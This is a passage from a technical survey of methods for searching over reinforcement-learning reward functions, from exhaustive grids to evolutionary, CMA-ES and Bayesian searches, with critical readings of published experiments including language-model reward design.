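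In another experiment, 96 candidates shared a budget of 15 runs on a task with a four-legged robot. Equal shares would have been only 16% of a run each, too little to train fully on the good rewards. Rules that quickly committed to the early leader depended heavily on luck, while D³RB consistently found an effective reward.

Zhang and colleagues warn that early performance can mislead, illustrating this with a reward that leads at first but then levels off below another. However, their theoretical guarantee assumes that one candidate's cumulative score is at least as high as every other's whenever they have had equal amounts of training. This assumption excludes the case in their illustration, so the evidence that the method handles such cases comes from the experiments.

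More recent results suggest that some decisions about allocation matter little. *A Bird's-Eye View* tested Eureka, in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises rewards, on ten robot-arm tasks with a fixed total of 80 candidates. One schedule tested 40 candidates in the first round and tapered to 5 in the last, and another did the reverse. Paired by task and seed, the two schedules differed by only 0.01 in average success rate (95% interval −0.03 to 0.01). Every candidate received a full training run of a million steps, so the result does not conflict with the gains from stopping weak candidates early.

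Some systems also save training time by starting each candidate's training from the best policy found so far, which skips the reset in step 3 of the original procedure. A later candidate can then score well because an earlier reward trained its policy, so its score reflects the whole sequence of rewards. A designer who plans to train new agents from scratch with the final reward should test it that way.

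### What stored histories can show

A search produces many histories, which the designer can rescore under new weights. As with feature expectations, the designer can store each history's feature totals once and then calculate its reward under any weights with one inner product. Rescoring 1,000 histories under 54,000 weight vectors takes 54 million inner products, which a computer can do in seconds.

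But this scores only the old behaviour, and new weights can change how the agent behaves. If they would have led the agent to a corner it never visited, no stored history shows what would have happened there.

In principle, the designer can correct for this by giving more weight to histories that the new agent would have been likely to produce. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the weight depends only on how likely each agent was to choose the recorded actions. A Q-learning agent with six actions and ε = 0.1 takes its preferred action with probability 0.917 and each of the others with probability 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. If the old agent took its preferred action at ten steps where the new agent would have preferred a different one, the history's weight falls by a factor of 55¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. Over a lifetime of 10,000 steps, almost none of the stored data remains usable.

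Stored experience is more useful for training than for estimating fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes LaRes, a 2025 system in which several agents, each with its own reward function, share one store of experience. The system recalculates the stored rewards for each agent, so all of them can learn from the same steps. Each agent still has to act in the environment before the system can measure its fitness.

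### Screening rewards before training

Stored histories can also help the designer reject a candidate before training. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, which uses a language model to write and revise reward code for robot arms. CARD trains with the first reward and stores 100 of the resulting attempts at the task, labelled as successes or failures. It then checks whether each revised reward ranks the successes above the failures. If the ranking is less than 80% accurate, CARD skips training and sends the language model examples of what went wrong. The check needs only the stored attempts, while a training run took from half an hour to about four hours.

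CARD compares average reward per step, because a failed attempt often lasts longer than a successful one and can collect more reward in total. But the agent maximises the discounted total. Suppose a reward gives 0.6 per step to a robot that finishes in 50 steps and 0.5 per step to one that hovers near the goal for 500. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are about 24 and 50, so the agent gets more reward by hovering. CARD's formula divides these totals by the number of steps, which gives 0.47 and 0.10, so the successful attempt scores higher and the reward passes.

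The check can also reject a useful reward, such as the hidden-worm agent's best one, which would rank many pairs of histories incorrectly.

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested CARD on 12 tasks, where it matched or beat the other automated methods. Removing the feedback from failed checks reduced performance on the three tasks they examined. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, CARD used about a tenth as many training steps as competing methods and performed somewhat worse, though the gap was smaller than the difference in training would suggest. Most of this reduction in training came from training one candidate per round instead of eight. The same researchers also tried a different check, which required each reward to score an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, so they removed it.

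## When can every candidate be tried?

The simplest search estimates the fitness of every candidate reward. Each weight could take infinitely many values, so the designer first discretises the space by choosing a short list of values for each weight. An exhaustive search, or grid search, then tests every combination.

If each of d weights can take k values, there are kᵈ candidates. Suppose each candidate needs N lifetimes of T steps, and the designer also tries m combinations of the agent's learning settings. The whole search then takes

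kᵈ × m × N × T

simulated steps. Doubling the number of values per weight multiplies this cost by 2ᵈ, which is 8 for three weights and 128 for seven. The work is easy to divide among computers, because no test depends on the result of another. But with ten values per weight, a thousand times as many computers would pay for only three more weights. Restricting the search to the unit sphere removes just one dimension.

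### Hunger and thirst

The 2009 experiment with food and water had four weights, few enough for an exhaustive search. Walls divided the agent's 6 × 6 grid into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another. Both stayed in place for a lifetime of 75,000 steps, but their corners varied between lifetimes. At each step, the agent could move, eat or drink, and moves sometimes failed.

Each meal added 1 to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, the agent became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasted ten steps on average. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, reused this grid and listed the distances between its corners as 5, 7, 10 or 15 steps. Even if every move succeeds, an agent that drinks and then walks to the food has a 59% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty if the food is 5 steps away, and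 a 21% chance if it is 15 steps away.

The agent used Q-learning, and its state consisted of its square, hunger and thirst. The reward was a table with one number between −1 and 1 for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such tables. Running every table for one lifetime takes 243 million steps in total.

The best table was the hunger-and-thirst one shown earlier, which gives a hungry agent −0.05 if it is thirsty and −0.01 if it is not. Agents with this reward learned to go back and forth between the water and the food. Many of the other tables also beat the best fitness-based reward throughout the agent's life.

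To find out how much the reward for avoiding thirst mattered, Singh and colleagues defined the thirst penalty as the difference between the two rewards for a hungry agent, which is 0.04 in the best table. They grouped the candidates by this penalty and plotted the highest fitness in each group, which peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward had a positive penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties produced any gain.

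The penalty probably has to be small so that a drink isn't worth much more than a meal. At 0.04 a step, a drink that lasts ten steps spares the agent about 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets for a meal. At 0.4 a step, the same drink would spare it about 4, as much as eight meals, and the agent would have good reason to stay near the water. Some candidates did keep agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best reward did, but those agents ate too rarely.

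### Food inside boxes

The Boxes experiment used the same grid, with a box in each of two randomly chosen corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. The box was then fully open, with a 0.1 probability of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 versions of the seven-weight table described earlier. Each version ran for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps, so each pair of learning settings required 108 billion steps. A program that simulated a million steps per second would need 30 hours per pair.

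The search ran under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the step condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

| Agent and boxes | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
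| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one closed, one half-open | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, a hungry agent received a higher reward when a box was half-open than when none was. This matters most in the step condition. There, the best fitness-based reward was −0.01 at every step of the foodless first half, whatever the agent did, so the agent had no reason to prefer the boxes to the rest of the grid. With the best reward, the agent's reward rose from −0.05 to −0.01 each time it opened a box. Q-learning passed this small gain back to earlier states, and the agent learned how to reach the boxes and open them.

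When food appeared, that agent had little left to learn except to eat while the box was half-open. Its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onward, while the agent with the fitness-based reward ate infrequently at first and more often as it learned. Singh and colleagues note that a shaping reward for handling boxes would have helped only if its effect had lasted until food appeared.

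They also report that the best reward led agents to run back and forth between the boxes, and that in most layouts this is better than waiting at one box. Dabney and Barto conclude instead that waiting is the optimal policy, because they calculate a 0.684 chance that a box closes before the agent could have reached the other one. Their formula and distances give about 0.57. More importantly, this chance does not determine how often the agent eats.

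An agent that waits gets a meal about every 12 steps, because the box takes ten steps to close and the agent takes one to open it and one to eat. If no move fails, an agent that walks between the boxes gets a meal about every 10 steps when they are 5 apart, every 11 when they are 7 apart, every 13 when they are 10 apart, and every 17 when they are 15 apart. Walking is therefore better in half of the layouts and waiting in the other half. A fixed reward does not have to favor either habit, because the agent can learn which is better in its own layout.

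### What a full grid adds

Singh and colleagues tested every candidate in order to study the rewards themselves. They said a more efficient search could exploit structure in the space of rewards, and left this for later work.

With a full grid, the designer can see how much the exact value of a quantity matters by fixing that quantity, taking the best result over all the others, and repeating this for each value. When these results are plotted against the value, a flat curve means the exact value matters little, and a sharp peak means it needs careful tuning. The best hunger-and-thirst table, for example, contained a thirst penalty of 0.04. The full grid also shows whether 0.02 or 0.2 did nearly as well and whether any reward without a penalty came close, which a search that returned only the best table would not.

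The same method can compare whole classes of rewards. Singh and colleagues compared three, each containing the one before: fitness-based rewards that give 0 between meals, all fitness-based rewards, and all rewards in the space. The gap between the first two comes from the choice of constant. Only the gap between the last two shows the benefit of rewarding something other than fitness.

An uneven sample of candidates is less reliable than a full search for judging which weights matter. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over twelve weights for innate drives, including drives to pick up, toggle and drop objects. Even five values per weight would give 244 million candidates, so the researchers used a random search and CMA-ES, a method that draws new candidates near earlier successes. Positive weights on picking up and toggling were associated with higher fitness,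 both across all candidates and in the random search alone. But the association for dropping objects reversed among the random-search candidates alone. Samples that cluster around a few successes can make an unimportant weight look helpful because those successes share it.

A full grid also provides a known best score for testing methods that need less computation. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) does this for a related problem, in which a designer can label the rewards of only some states and has to choose which. In one small domain with 10% of the rewards labelled, brute force scored 7.0. A greedy method that adds one label at a time and an evolutionary search with a large budget both matched that score, but the evolutionary search scored only 5.0 with a smaller budget. Without brute force, the designer could not have known that the first two methods had found the best choice. Brute force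 was feasible because it skipped states whose reward was zero, since labelling those changes nothing.

### What the grid leaves out

Exhaustive search tries only the values the designer lists. In the hunger-and-thirst experiment, 3,240 candidates allow between seven and eight values for each of the four weights. Eight evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 would be 0.29 apart. The smallest positive thirst penalty would then be seven times the best one, and the search would probably have missed the peak. Values spaced 0.01 apart would have included it, but the search would have had to try 1.6 billion candidates.

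The lists therefore had to be finer where small differences mattered, and the designer had to know roughly where that was. For the boxes, Singh and colleagues had seven weights and 54,000 candidates, which is fewer than five values per weight on average. They say they chose the values based on their experience with various reward functions in those environments. Part of the search was therefore manual, and the count of 54,000 leaves out the trials behind that choice. A designer with a new problem would have to repeat this work or search a much finer grid.

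Better rewards may also lie between the grid points. Dabney and Barto took the best reward from an exhaustive search in the boxes world and tested it with a different learning algorithm, which chose actions by softmax. Over 30 lifetimes, the agent's total fitness was 13,374 with this reward, compared with 11,847 with a simple handmade reward based on fitness. A reward from their gradient search reached 13,833, about 3% more than the grid's best reward. Some of that advantage may come from the change of agent, since they fitted their reward to the new agent. In the hunger-and-thirst world, their search took minutes instead of hours and found a reward almost as good as the grid's.

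### A model of happiness

Grid search is still useful when a researcher wants to know which parts of a reward are worth having. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used it to ask why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They gave Q-learning agents the reward

w₁ r + w₂ [r − Q(s, a)] + w₃ (r − ρ)

where r is the objective reward, whose total over a lifetime is the agent's fitness. The second term compares r with the agent's current estimate for the action it took, which stands for its expectation. The third compares r with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. They call these terms Objective, Expect and Compare, and treat the whole sum as a simple measure of the agent's momentary happiness.

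The agents lived in gridworlds with one food square worth 1, some poison squares worth −1, and sinkholes that were hard to leave. Each of the three weights could take 11 values from 0 to 1, which gives 11³ − 1 = 1,330 combinations, excluding the one with all zeros. Dubey and colleagues also searched over aspiration levels, learning rates and exploration rates, and averaged fitness over 100 environments. They reported the best agent in each of seven classes, defined by which weights were above zero. The table shows four of the seven.

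| World | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped mainly because it made the agent explore. With ρ = 0.9, an empty square gives −0.9, which works like the negative constants discussed earlier. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic starting values. However, the two are mathematically equivalent when the aspiration level is fixed and the agent's life is not divided into episodes. With γ = 0.99, for example, setting ρ to 0.9 has the same effect as using r alone and starting every Q-value at 90.

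Expectations helped when the food moved. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step at the food comes to value that square at 100 and is slow to leave after the food has gone. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the value settles at 5, and adding expectations brings it down to about 1, so the agent leaves sooner.

The search also showed that fitness was highest at a moderate aspiration level. An agent with a negative aspiration level gets a positive reward on empty squares and may never look for food. On a larger 13 × 13 grid, agents with only the Compare term sometimes took three steps to reach food that was one step away. They delayed because reaching the food moved them to squares they had learned to give very low values. Adding the Expect term raised average fitness on this grid from 103 to 130.

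Some differences between classes are less meaningful than they look. The reward can be rewritten as

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) r − w₃ρ − w₂Q(s, a)

Because the Q-table started at zero, scaling the first two terms together does not change the agent's behaviour. Only w₂ and the ratio w₃ρ/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) affect it. The search over w₁, w₂, w₃ and ρ is therefore two-dimensional, and many grid points produce the same behaviour.

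Adding the Objective term to the Expect term should make no difference, because w₁ then only changes the scale. Yet in the first world, the best agent with both terms scored 1,322, against 1,447 for the best agent with Expect alone. This gap is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance can explain it, and it shows roughly how noisy the other comparisons are. The gap of 775 between Compare and Objective is far too large to dismiss as chance.

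### Adding a model of pain

*Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, January 2026) uses the same three terms and subtracts a fourth, w₄ times the agent's belief that it is in pain. The agent cannot observe pain directly, so at each step it treats a negative happiness value as a harmful signal and any other value as harmless, then updates its belief using fixed probabilities. One set of probabilities represents normal pain and another chronic pain.

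Each of the four weights could take seven values, and the aspiration level could take eight. Removing duplicates left 2,401 combinations of the happiness terms. Pain had 13 options: none, or one of six positive weights with either pain model. Petrowski and Gašić ran each of the resulting 31,213 rewards with five learning rates and two exploration rates, for a total of 312,130 combinations. They generated 300 lifetimes for every combination in each of two 7 × 7 gridworlds, or about 94 million per world. The two searches together took about 700 billion steps.

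In the first world, the agent lived for 2,500 steps and the food stayed in one place. In the second, the agent lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Fitness was the number of steps the agent spent at the food.

| Happiness terms | Pain model | Fixed food | Moving food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective only | None | 1,859 | 1,587 |
| Objective only | Normal | 2,280 | 3,102 |
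| Objective only | Chronic | 2,266 | 4,143 |
| Compare only | None | 2,272 | 4,171 |
| Compare only | Normal | 2,269 | 4,173 |
| Compare only | Chronic | 2,270 | 4,178 |
| All three | None | 2,291 | 4,195 |
| All three | Normal | 2,311 | 4,210 |
| All three | Chronic | 2,301 | 4,236 |

Petrowski and Gašić conclude that agents with a pain signal generally outperform those without one. The gains are large when the reward contains only the Objective term but almost disappear when it contains Compare. With all three terms, the best pain model adds about 1%.

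The chronic-pain model gives harmful signals a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so the signals carry no information and the agent's belief stays at about 0.78 for life. The model therefore subtracts the same amount from every reward. With moving food, the best Objective-only agent with chronic pain had w₁ = 0.7 and w₄ = 0.9, which gives a reward of 0 at the food and −0.7 everywhere else. A Compare-only reward with ρ = 1 has the same pattern, and the best agent in that class scored almost the same. A constant penalty is enough to produce the chronic agent's behaviour, which Petrowski and Gašić liken to seeking relief in addiction.

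They also compare the normal and chronic models, which scored 3,102 and 4,143 when the food moved and the reward used only the Objective term. That difference may come from the limits of the grid. Objective happiness is never negative in these worlds, so the normal model receives only harmless signals and its belief settles at about 0.05. Its best agent used the smallest positive w₁, 0.1, and the largest w₄, 1, equivalent to an aspiration level of about 0.54. That was the highest level the normal model could reach on the grid, while the chronic model could reach 1. When the best candidate lies at the edge of the grid, the designer should extend the range before drawing conclusions.

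With a few weights, a grid can cover a wider range of values, but some spaces are far too large for any grid. In another experiment, Dubey and colleagues let the aspiration level change every 50 steps of a 5,000-step life. With ten possible levels at each of the 100 choices, there were 10¹⁰⁰ possible schedules. Instead of testing them all, they chose the best level for the first 50 steps, fixed it, and then did the same for each later block of 50, which requires about 1,000 tests at most.

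## How do heuristic searches find good weights with fewer trials?

When a grid would hold too many candidate rewards to test, the designer can test a small share of the possible weights. Some searches draw the weights at random. Others use the fitness scores so far to choose which weights to try next, which saves trials only if similar weights tend to have similar fitness.

### Random directions

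To draw a random direction, the designer draws each weight from a normal distribution and divides the vector by its length. In the five-behaviour example, the best reachable behaviour occupies 37.9° of the 360° circle, so each draw finds it with probability 0.105. The chance that n draws all miss is 0.895ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 27. Ten directions spaced 36° apart would be certain to find it, but the designer would need to know the 37.9° width to choose that spacing.

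If a small share p of all directions is good enough, about 3/p random draws will find one with 95% probability. This formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so random search does well when some weights hardly matter. For example, if only two of three weights affect fitness, a 10 × 10 × 10 grid tests 100 different pairs of those two, ten times each, while 1,000 random draws test 1,000 different pairs.

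Random search assumes nothing about how fitness varies between neighbouring weights. It can't get stuck on a plateau, but nothing guides it towards a narrow peak. Noise affects only the final choice of weights, so the designer can reduce its effect by retesting the highest-scoring weights in new lifetimes.

If all the weights matter, p shrinks quickly as their number grows. Suppose the good directions form a cone as wide as the target on the circle, extending 18.9° from its centre. The table gives the cone's share of all directions, the minimum number of spaced directions that could guarantee a hit, and the number of random draws needed for a 95% chance of one.

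| Weights | Share of directions | Spaced directions, at least | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 10 | 27 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 37 | 110 |
| 4 | 0.75% | 134 | 399 |
| 7 | 0.019% | about 5,300 | about 15,700 |
| 10 | 0.00054% | about 185,000 | about 550,000 |

Each extra weight multiplies the cost by between three and about four. The factor approaches 1/sin 18.9°, or 3.1, so the growth is exponential.

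### Evolving a population of weights

An evolutionary search keeps a population of weight vectors and makes new ones from those that did well. Differential evolution, a common version, works like this:

1. Draw a population of random weight vectors and estimate the fitness of each.
2. For each member w, pick two other members, u and v, and calculate a mutant, w_best + 0.5(u − v), where w_best is the best member so far.
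3. Build a trial vector by taking each weight from the mutant with probability 0.7 and from w otherwise.
4. Estimate the trial's fitness. If it is at least as high as w's, replace w with the trial.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

For example, if w_best = (0.2, 0.9), u = (0.5, 0.4) and v = (0.1, 0.6), the mutant is (0.4, 0.8). As the population gathers in one area, u and v become more alike, so the steps get shorter.

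The method assumes that good weights lie near other good weights, or can be reached by combining them. Step 4 accepts ties, which lets members drift across a plateau. Drift matters in a step-shaped landscape like that of the five behaviours. From 0°, a random change with a standard deviation of 10° has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the best behaviour, which starts at 33.7°, while a change with a standard deviation of 40° has about a 16% chance. A search that takes small steps therefore has to drift across the plateau first. It may also miss a narrow peak if the population has already gathered around a broad, lower one.

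When scores are noisy, a mediocre vector can get a high score by luck and stay in the population for a long time, because the steps above never retest it. The designer can retest the survivors in each round, but this leaves fewer trials for new candidates.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, used differential evolution to tune three to seven reward weights in four simulated control tasks. Their version, DEHB, trains many candidates for a ninth of a full run, then trains the promising ones for a third of a run, and finally for a full run. They averaged each candidate's fitness over three training seeds and retrained the winner with ten more. Each search took the equivalent of 133 full training runs with one learning algorithm and 80 with another.

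They also tuned the agent's learning settings, such as its learning rate and discount factor, together with the reward. They tested whether this was necessary by mapping pairs of one learning setting and one reward weight in a lunar landing task, with 100 values of each and ten seeds per combination. The best value of one often depended on the other. The combined search significantly beat the baseline in half of the environments and was competitive in the rest. It also matched the separate searches on the same budget, even though it had a larger space to cover.

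Evolution can also work by elimination. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) divided the screen of the video game Pong into three regions and assigned each a reward of 0 or 1 for when the ball was there, giving eight possible reward functions. They started with three, dropped the worst after every million steps of training, and added new ones until they had tried all eight. The best reward function for winning rewarded the agent while the ball was behind its opponent's paddle. When the goal was to lose, the search selected zero for every region, because an agent that learns nothing loses anyway.

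### CMA-ES

Covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA-ES, keeps a probability distribution over weights instead of a fixed population. It draws each candidate as

w = m + σz, with z ~ N(0, C)

where m is the centre of the distribution, σ is the overall step size, and the covariance matrix C determines its shape. After scoring a batch of candidates, the algorithm makes three changes. It moves m to a weighted average of the better half. It stretches C along the directions in which the better candidates lay. It raises σ if recent moves of m pointed the same way, and lowers it if they cancelled out.

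Suppose the three best candidates in a batch lie at (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6) relative to m. If all three count equally, m moves by their average, (0.2, 0.4), and C stretches along the line on which the second weight changes twice as much as the first. The next batch contains more candidates along that line. This helps when two weights have to change together, which a search that changes one weight at a time handles poorly.

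CMA-ES relies on fitness having a fairly consistent slope across the area it samples. It uses only the ranking of the candidates, so an unusually high score has no more influence than any other first-place score. Averaging over the better half also reduces the effect of ranking mistakes. But if the noise is larger than the real differences in fitness, or if the whole batch lies on a plateau, the ranking is random and m drifts at random. The algorithm can also miss a peak that is narrow compared with σ. When only the direction of w affects the agent, fitness is constant along every ray from the origin, so the designer can remove one dimension from the search by holding one weight fixed, provided its sign is known.

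*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) avoids training an agent for every candidate reward, which is the most demanding part of such a search. It controls a simulated humanoid robot with a pretrained policy that can follow a new reward without further training. A language model proposes the structure of the reward, and CMA-ES tunes its weights and thresholds, using 192 simulated attempts per proposal. This division of labour makes sense because *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that most rewards written by language models are weighted sums, and that later revisions mainly tune the coefficients.

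Xu and colleagues guard against noise in two ways. They test all the tuned proposals under the same starting conditions as the current best reward. They then evaluate the strongest proposal and the current best three more times each, and accept the proposal only if its lead exceeds the variation between repeated runs.

### Bayesian optimisation

If each trial takes hours, the designer may have time for only a few dozen. Bayesian optimisation uses extra computation to choose each one. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model gives a predicted fitness and an uncertainty for every untested w. The uncertainty is small near tested weights and grows with distance from them.

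Suppose that before any tests, the model predicts a fitness of 50 for every reward, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the noise in each test has a standard deviation of 5. If the first reward scores 60, the model estimates its true fitness as 50 + 10 × 100/(100 + 25) = 58 and treats the other 2 points as noise. For a nearby reward whose fitness has a correlation of 0.8 with the first reward's, it predicts 56.4 with a standard deviation of 7. For a distant reward with no correlation, it still predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 10.

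An acquisition function turns these predictions into a choice. One simple version picks the reward with the highest value of

predicted fitness + κ × standard deviation

With κ = 1, the nearby reward scores 63.4 and the distant one scores 60, so the search stays close to its first success. With κ = 3, the distant reward scores higher, at 80 to 77.4. After each test, the program updates the model and chooses the next reward to test.

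The correlations encode an assumption that fitness changes smoothly over some typical distance. Where fitness jumps suddenly, as it does between the five behaviours, the model predicts a gradual change instead. The search can also miss a peak much narrower than the typical distance if it lies between two tested points, because the model predicts no peak there and assigns little uncertainty to that prediction. Plateaus are less of a problem because, when the predictions are all equal, the uncertainty term directs the search to unexplored areas. The model also allows for noise explicitly, although a simple version assumes that every reward is equally noisy, which may be badly wrong.

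### AutoRL

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) reports an early large-scale search of this kind, run with a system called AutoRL. AutoRL chooses its trials with a Gaussian process, although the paper describes it as evolutionary. The four tasks used simulated bodies: a four-legged "ant", a two-legged walker, a humanoid that had to stand up, and one that had to travel. Each task's reward had three or four weights, covering achievement (speed or height), control effort, staying alive and, except for the walker, impacts.

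Each search trained up to 1,000 agents in batches of 100, with random reward weights for the first batch. With SAC, one of the two learning algorithms, each agent trained for 2 million steps, so a full search took 2 billion steps. Fitness was the distance travelled or the height reached, averaged over 50 test runs. In a second set of searches, fitness was the total of the standard hand-designed reward.

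The rewards found by search beat the hand-tuned ones, but Faust and colleagues show these gains only in graphs. Their best-known figure, a 489% improvement on the travelling humanoid with SAC, is measured against agents that used the standard reward with tuned learning settings. This is arguably a fairer comparison than one with hand-tuned rewards, since both searches could pick the best of many trials. With SAC, tuning the reward beat tuning the learning settings on all four tasks, though only slightly on the simpler ones. With the other algorithm, PPO, it did so only on the walker and the travelling humanoid.

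The best rewards again included features that fitness did not measure. For the travelling humanoid trained with SAC, fitness counted only distance, but the best reward weighted control cost at 0.99, speed at 0.91 and staying alive at 0.06. These values come from a single search, so other weights might have worked just as well.

Measuring fitness by height also helped the search avoid a plateau, because it rewarded partial progress. A humanoid counts as standing at about 1.4 metres, but few agents got that high. Many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, perhaps after learning to sit up or rise to one knee. A measure that counted only full standing would have scored all of these agents zero, so the search could not have ranked them.

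### Searching over rewards for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually scores only the finished answer, so the language model has to learn which of its tokens (words or parts of words) earned the score. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, spread the score over the tokens. They used SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each token contributed to the score, and the reward model's attention, which indicates the tokens it drew on most. The weights set how much of the reward was distributed according to each of these three measures and how much was still given at the end of the answer.

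The weights had to add up to 1, which left one method with only one number to tune. Each search had 25 trials. The first five were spread evenly over the space, and Bayesian optimisation chose the rest. Each trial trained the language model on only 80 examples, and fitness was the average score on separate validation questions. The table shows results on a dataset of requests for help. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from the same model before reinforcement learning.

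| Reward | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| SHAP, weight set by hand | 5.91 | 54.0% |
| SHAP, weight searched | 5.99 | 55.8% |
| SHAP and LIME, weights searched | 6.58 | 56.3% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, weights searched | 5.74 | 51.0% |

The last row scored lower than the row above after adding a weight for attention, although the search could have matched that row by setting the new weight to zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that 25 trials were probably too few to explore the extra weight. Setting a weight by hand also sometimes worked better than searching. On a second dataset, the hand-set weights for SHAP alone and for LIME alone each gave an average score of 4.46, compared with 4.37 for the searched weights.

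A cruder outer search selects only which terms to include. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math word problems. Three fixed rewards covered the answer's format and correctness. A larger language model wrote 50 more reward functions, and the researchers tested each by adding it to the fixed three and training for 500 steps. They then added together several of the best without fitting weights, so each extra function had a weight of 0 or 1. This allows 2⁵⁰ combinations, of which they tested seven.

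The best combination raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.609 with the fixed rewards alone to 0.795. A randomly drawn set of five extra rewards scored 0.047, so adding terms at full weight can ruin training. Tuning their weights might have prevented this, because with equal weights, a function that returns large numbers can outweigh the others.

Ahmadi and colleagues used the same 1,319 test questions to rank the candidates and to compute the final scores. Given the uncertainty they report, picking the best of 50 could have inflated the result by a few hundredths, much less than the gain of 0.19. Retraining three times with the best combination gave 0.785 ± 0.013. This checks whether the score came from a lucky training run, but not whether the combination happened to suit those particular test questions.

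### Weights that change during training

The best weights early in training may not be the best ones later. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a schedule of weights in two gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key in one of three rooms and use it to get to a ball. The reward was

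r = r_task + 0.003 [w₁(t)φ₁ + w₂(t)φ₂ + w₃(t)φ₃]

where r_task pays only for success, and pays more for a quick one. The first feature, agency, is 1 when an action changes the agent's position, direction or load. The second, novelty, is 1/√N after N visits to a state. The third, reactivity, rises from 0 to 1 as the agent gets closer to the goal. Each weight had values at five evenly spaced points in training, with straight lines between them, which makes 15 parameters.

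CMA-ES, its relative xNES, differential evolution and L-SHADE each searched for 15 generations with a starting population of 12. L-SHADE is a variant of differential evolution that adapts its settings and shrinks its population. For each candidate schedule, the program trained one agent from scratch, always with random seed 42. Fitness was the agent's average task reward over 50 test episodes, which also used a fixed seed. The program then ran training ten times with the best schedule from each search, using seeds 42 to 51.

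| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 ± 0.135 | 0.871 ± 0.094 |
| CMA-ES | 0.714 ± 0.139 | 0.902 ± 0.105 |
| xNES | 0.672 ± 0.139 | 0.755 ± 0.223 |
| Differential evolution | 0.730 ± 0.119 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |
| L-SHADE | 0.744 ± 0.083 | 0.266 ± 0.408 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs. L-SHADE's lead on DoorKey is about 1.5 standard errors, and CMA-ES's lead on KeyCorridor is less than one. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba ran no significance tests because ten seeds might be too few to detect effects of this size.

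On KeyCorridor, the schedules from differential evolution and L-SHADE scored zero on seven of the ten seeds in the retest, probably because the search had fitted them to its single training seed, 42. The retest slightly favored these schedules because it included that seed. Averaging over three seeds during the search, as Dierkes and colleagues did, would have tripled the number of training runs. For each search, retraining the five best schedules with ten new seeds would have added only 50 runs to about 180.

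The size of the bonuses may also have contributed to the zeros. An agent that stays next to the goal gets a reactivity bonus of almost 0.003w₃ at every step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to nearly 0.3w₃ over a long episode. The search allowed weights up to about 10, but once w₃ is above about 3.5, waiting beside the goal is worth more than the task reward for reaching it, which is at most 1. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba notes that the two schedules that failed on KeyCorridor gave more weight to the three signals than the other two schedules did.

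Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba suggests that CMA-ES and xNES suit easier tasks and that the differential evolution methods suit harder ones. The KeyCorridor results are weak evidence for this. Every search found its best fitness in the first generation, so the comparison mostly reflects which schedules each algorithm happened to start with.

### Evolving the formula itself

All these searches choose weights for features that the designer has already written. Genetic programming also evolves the formula itself. Each candidate is a small program that calculates the reward from the agent's state. The search makes new programs by changing parts of successful ones or swapping parts between them, so a product such as hunger times thirst can appear without the designer listing it as a feature.

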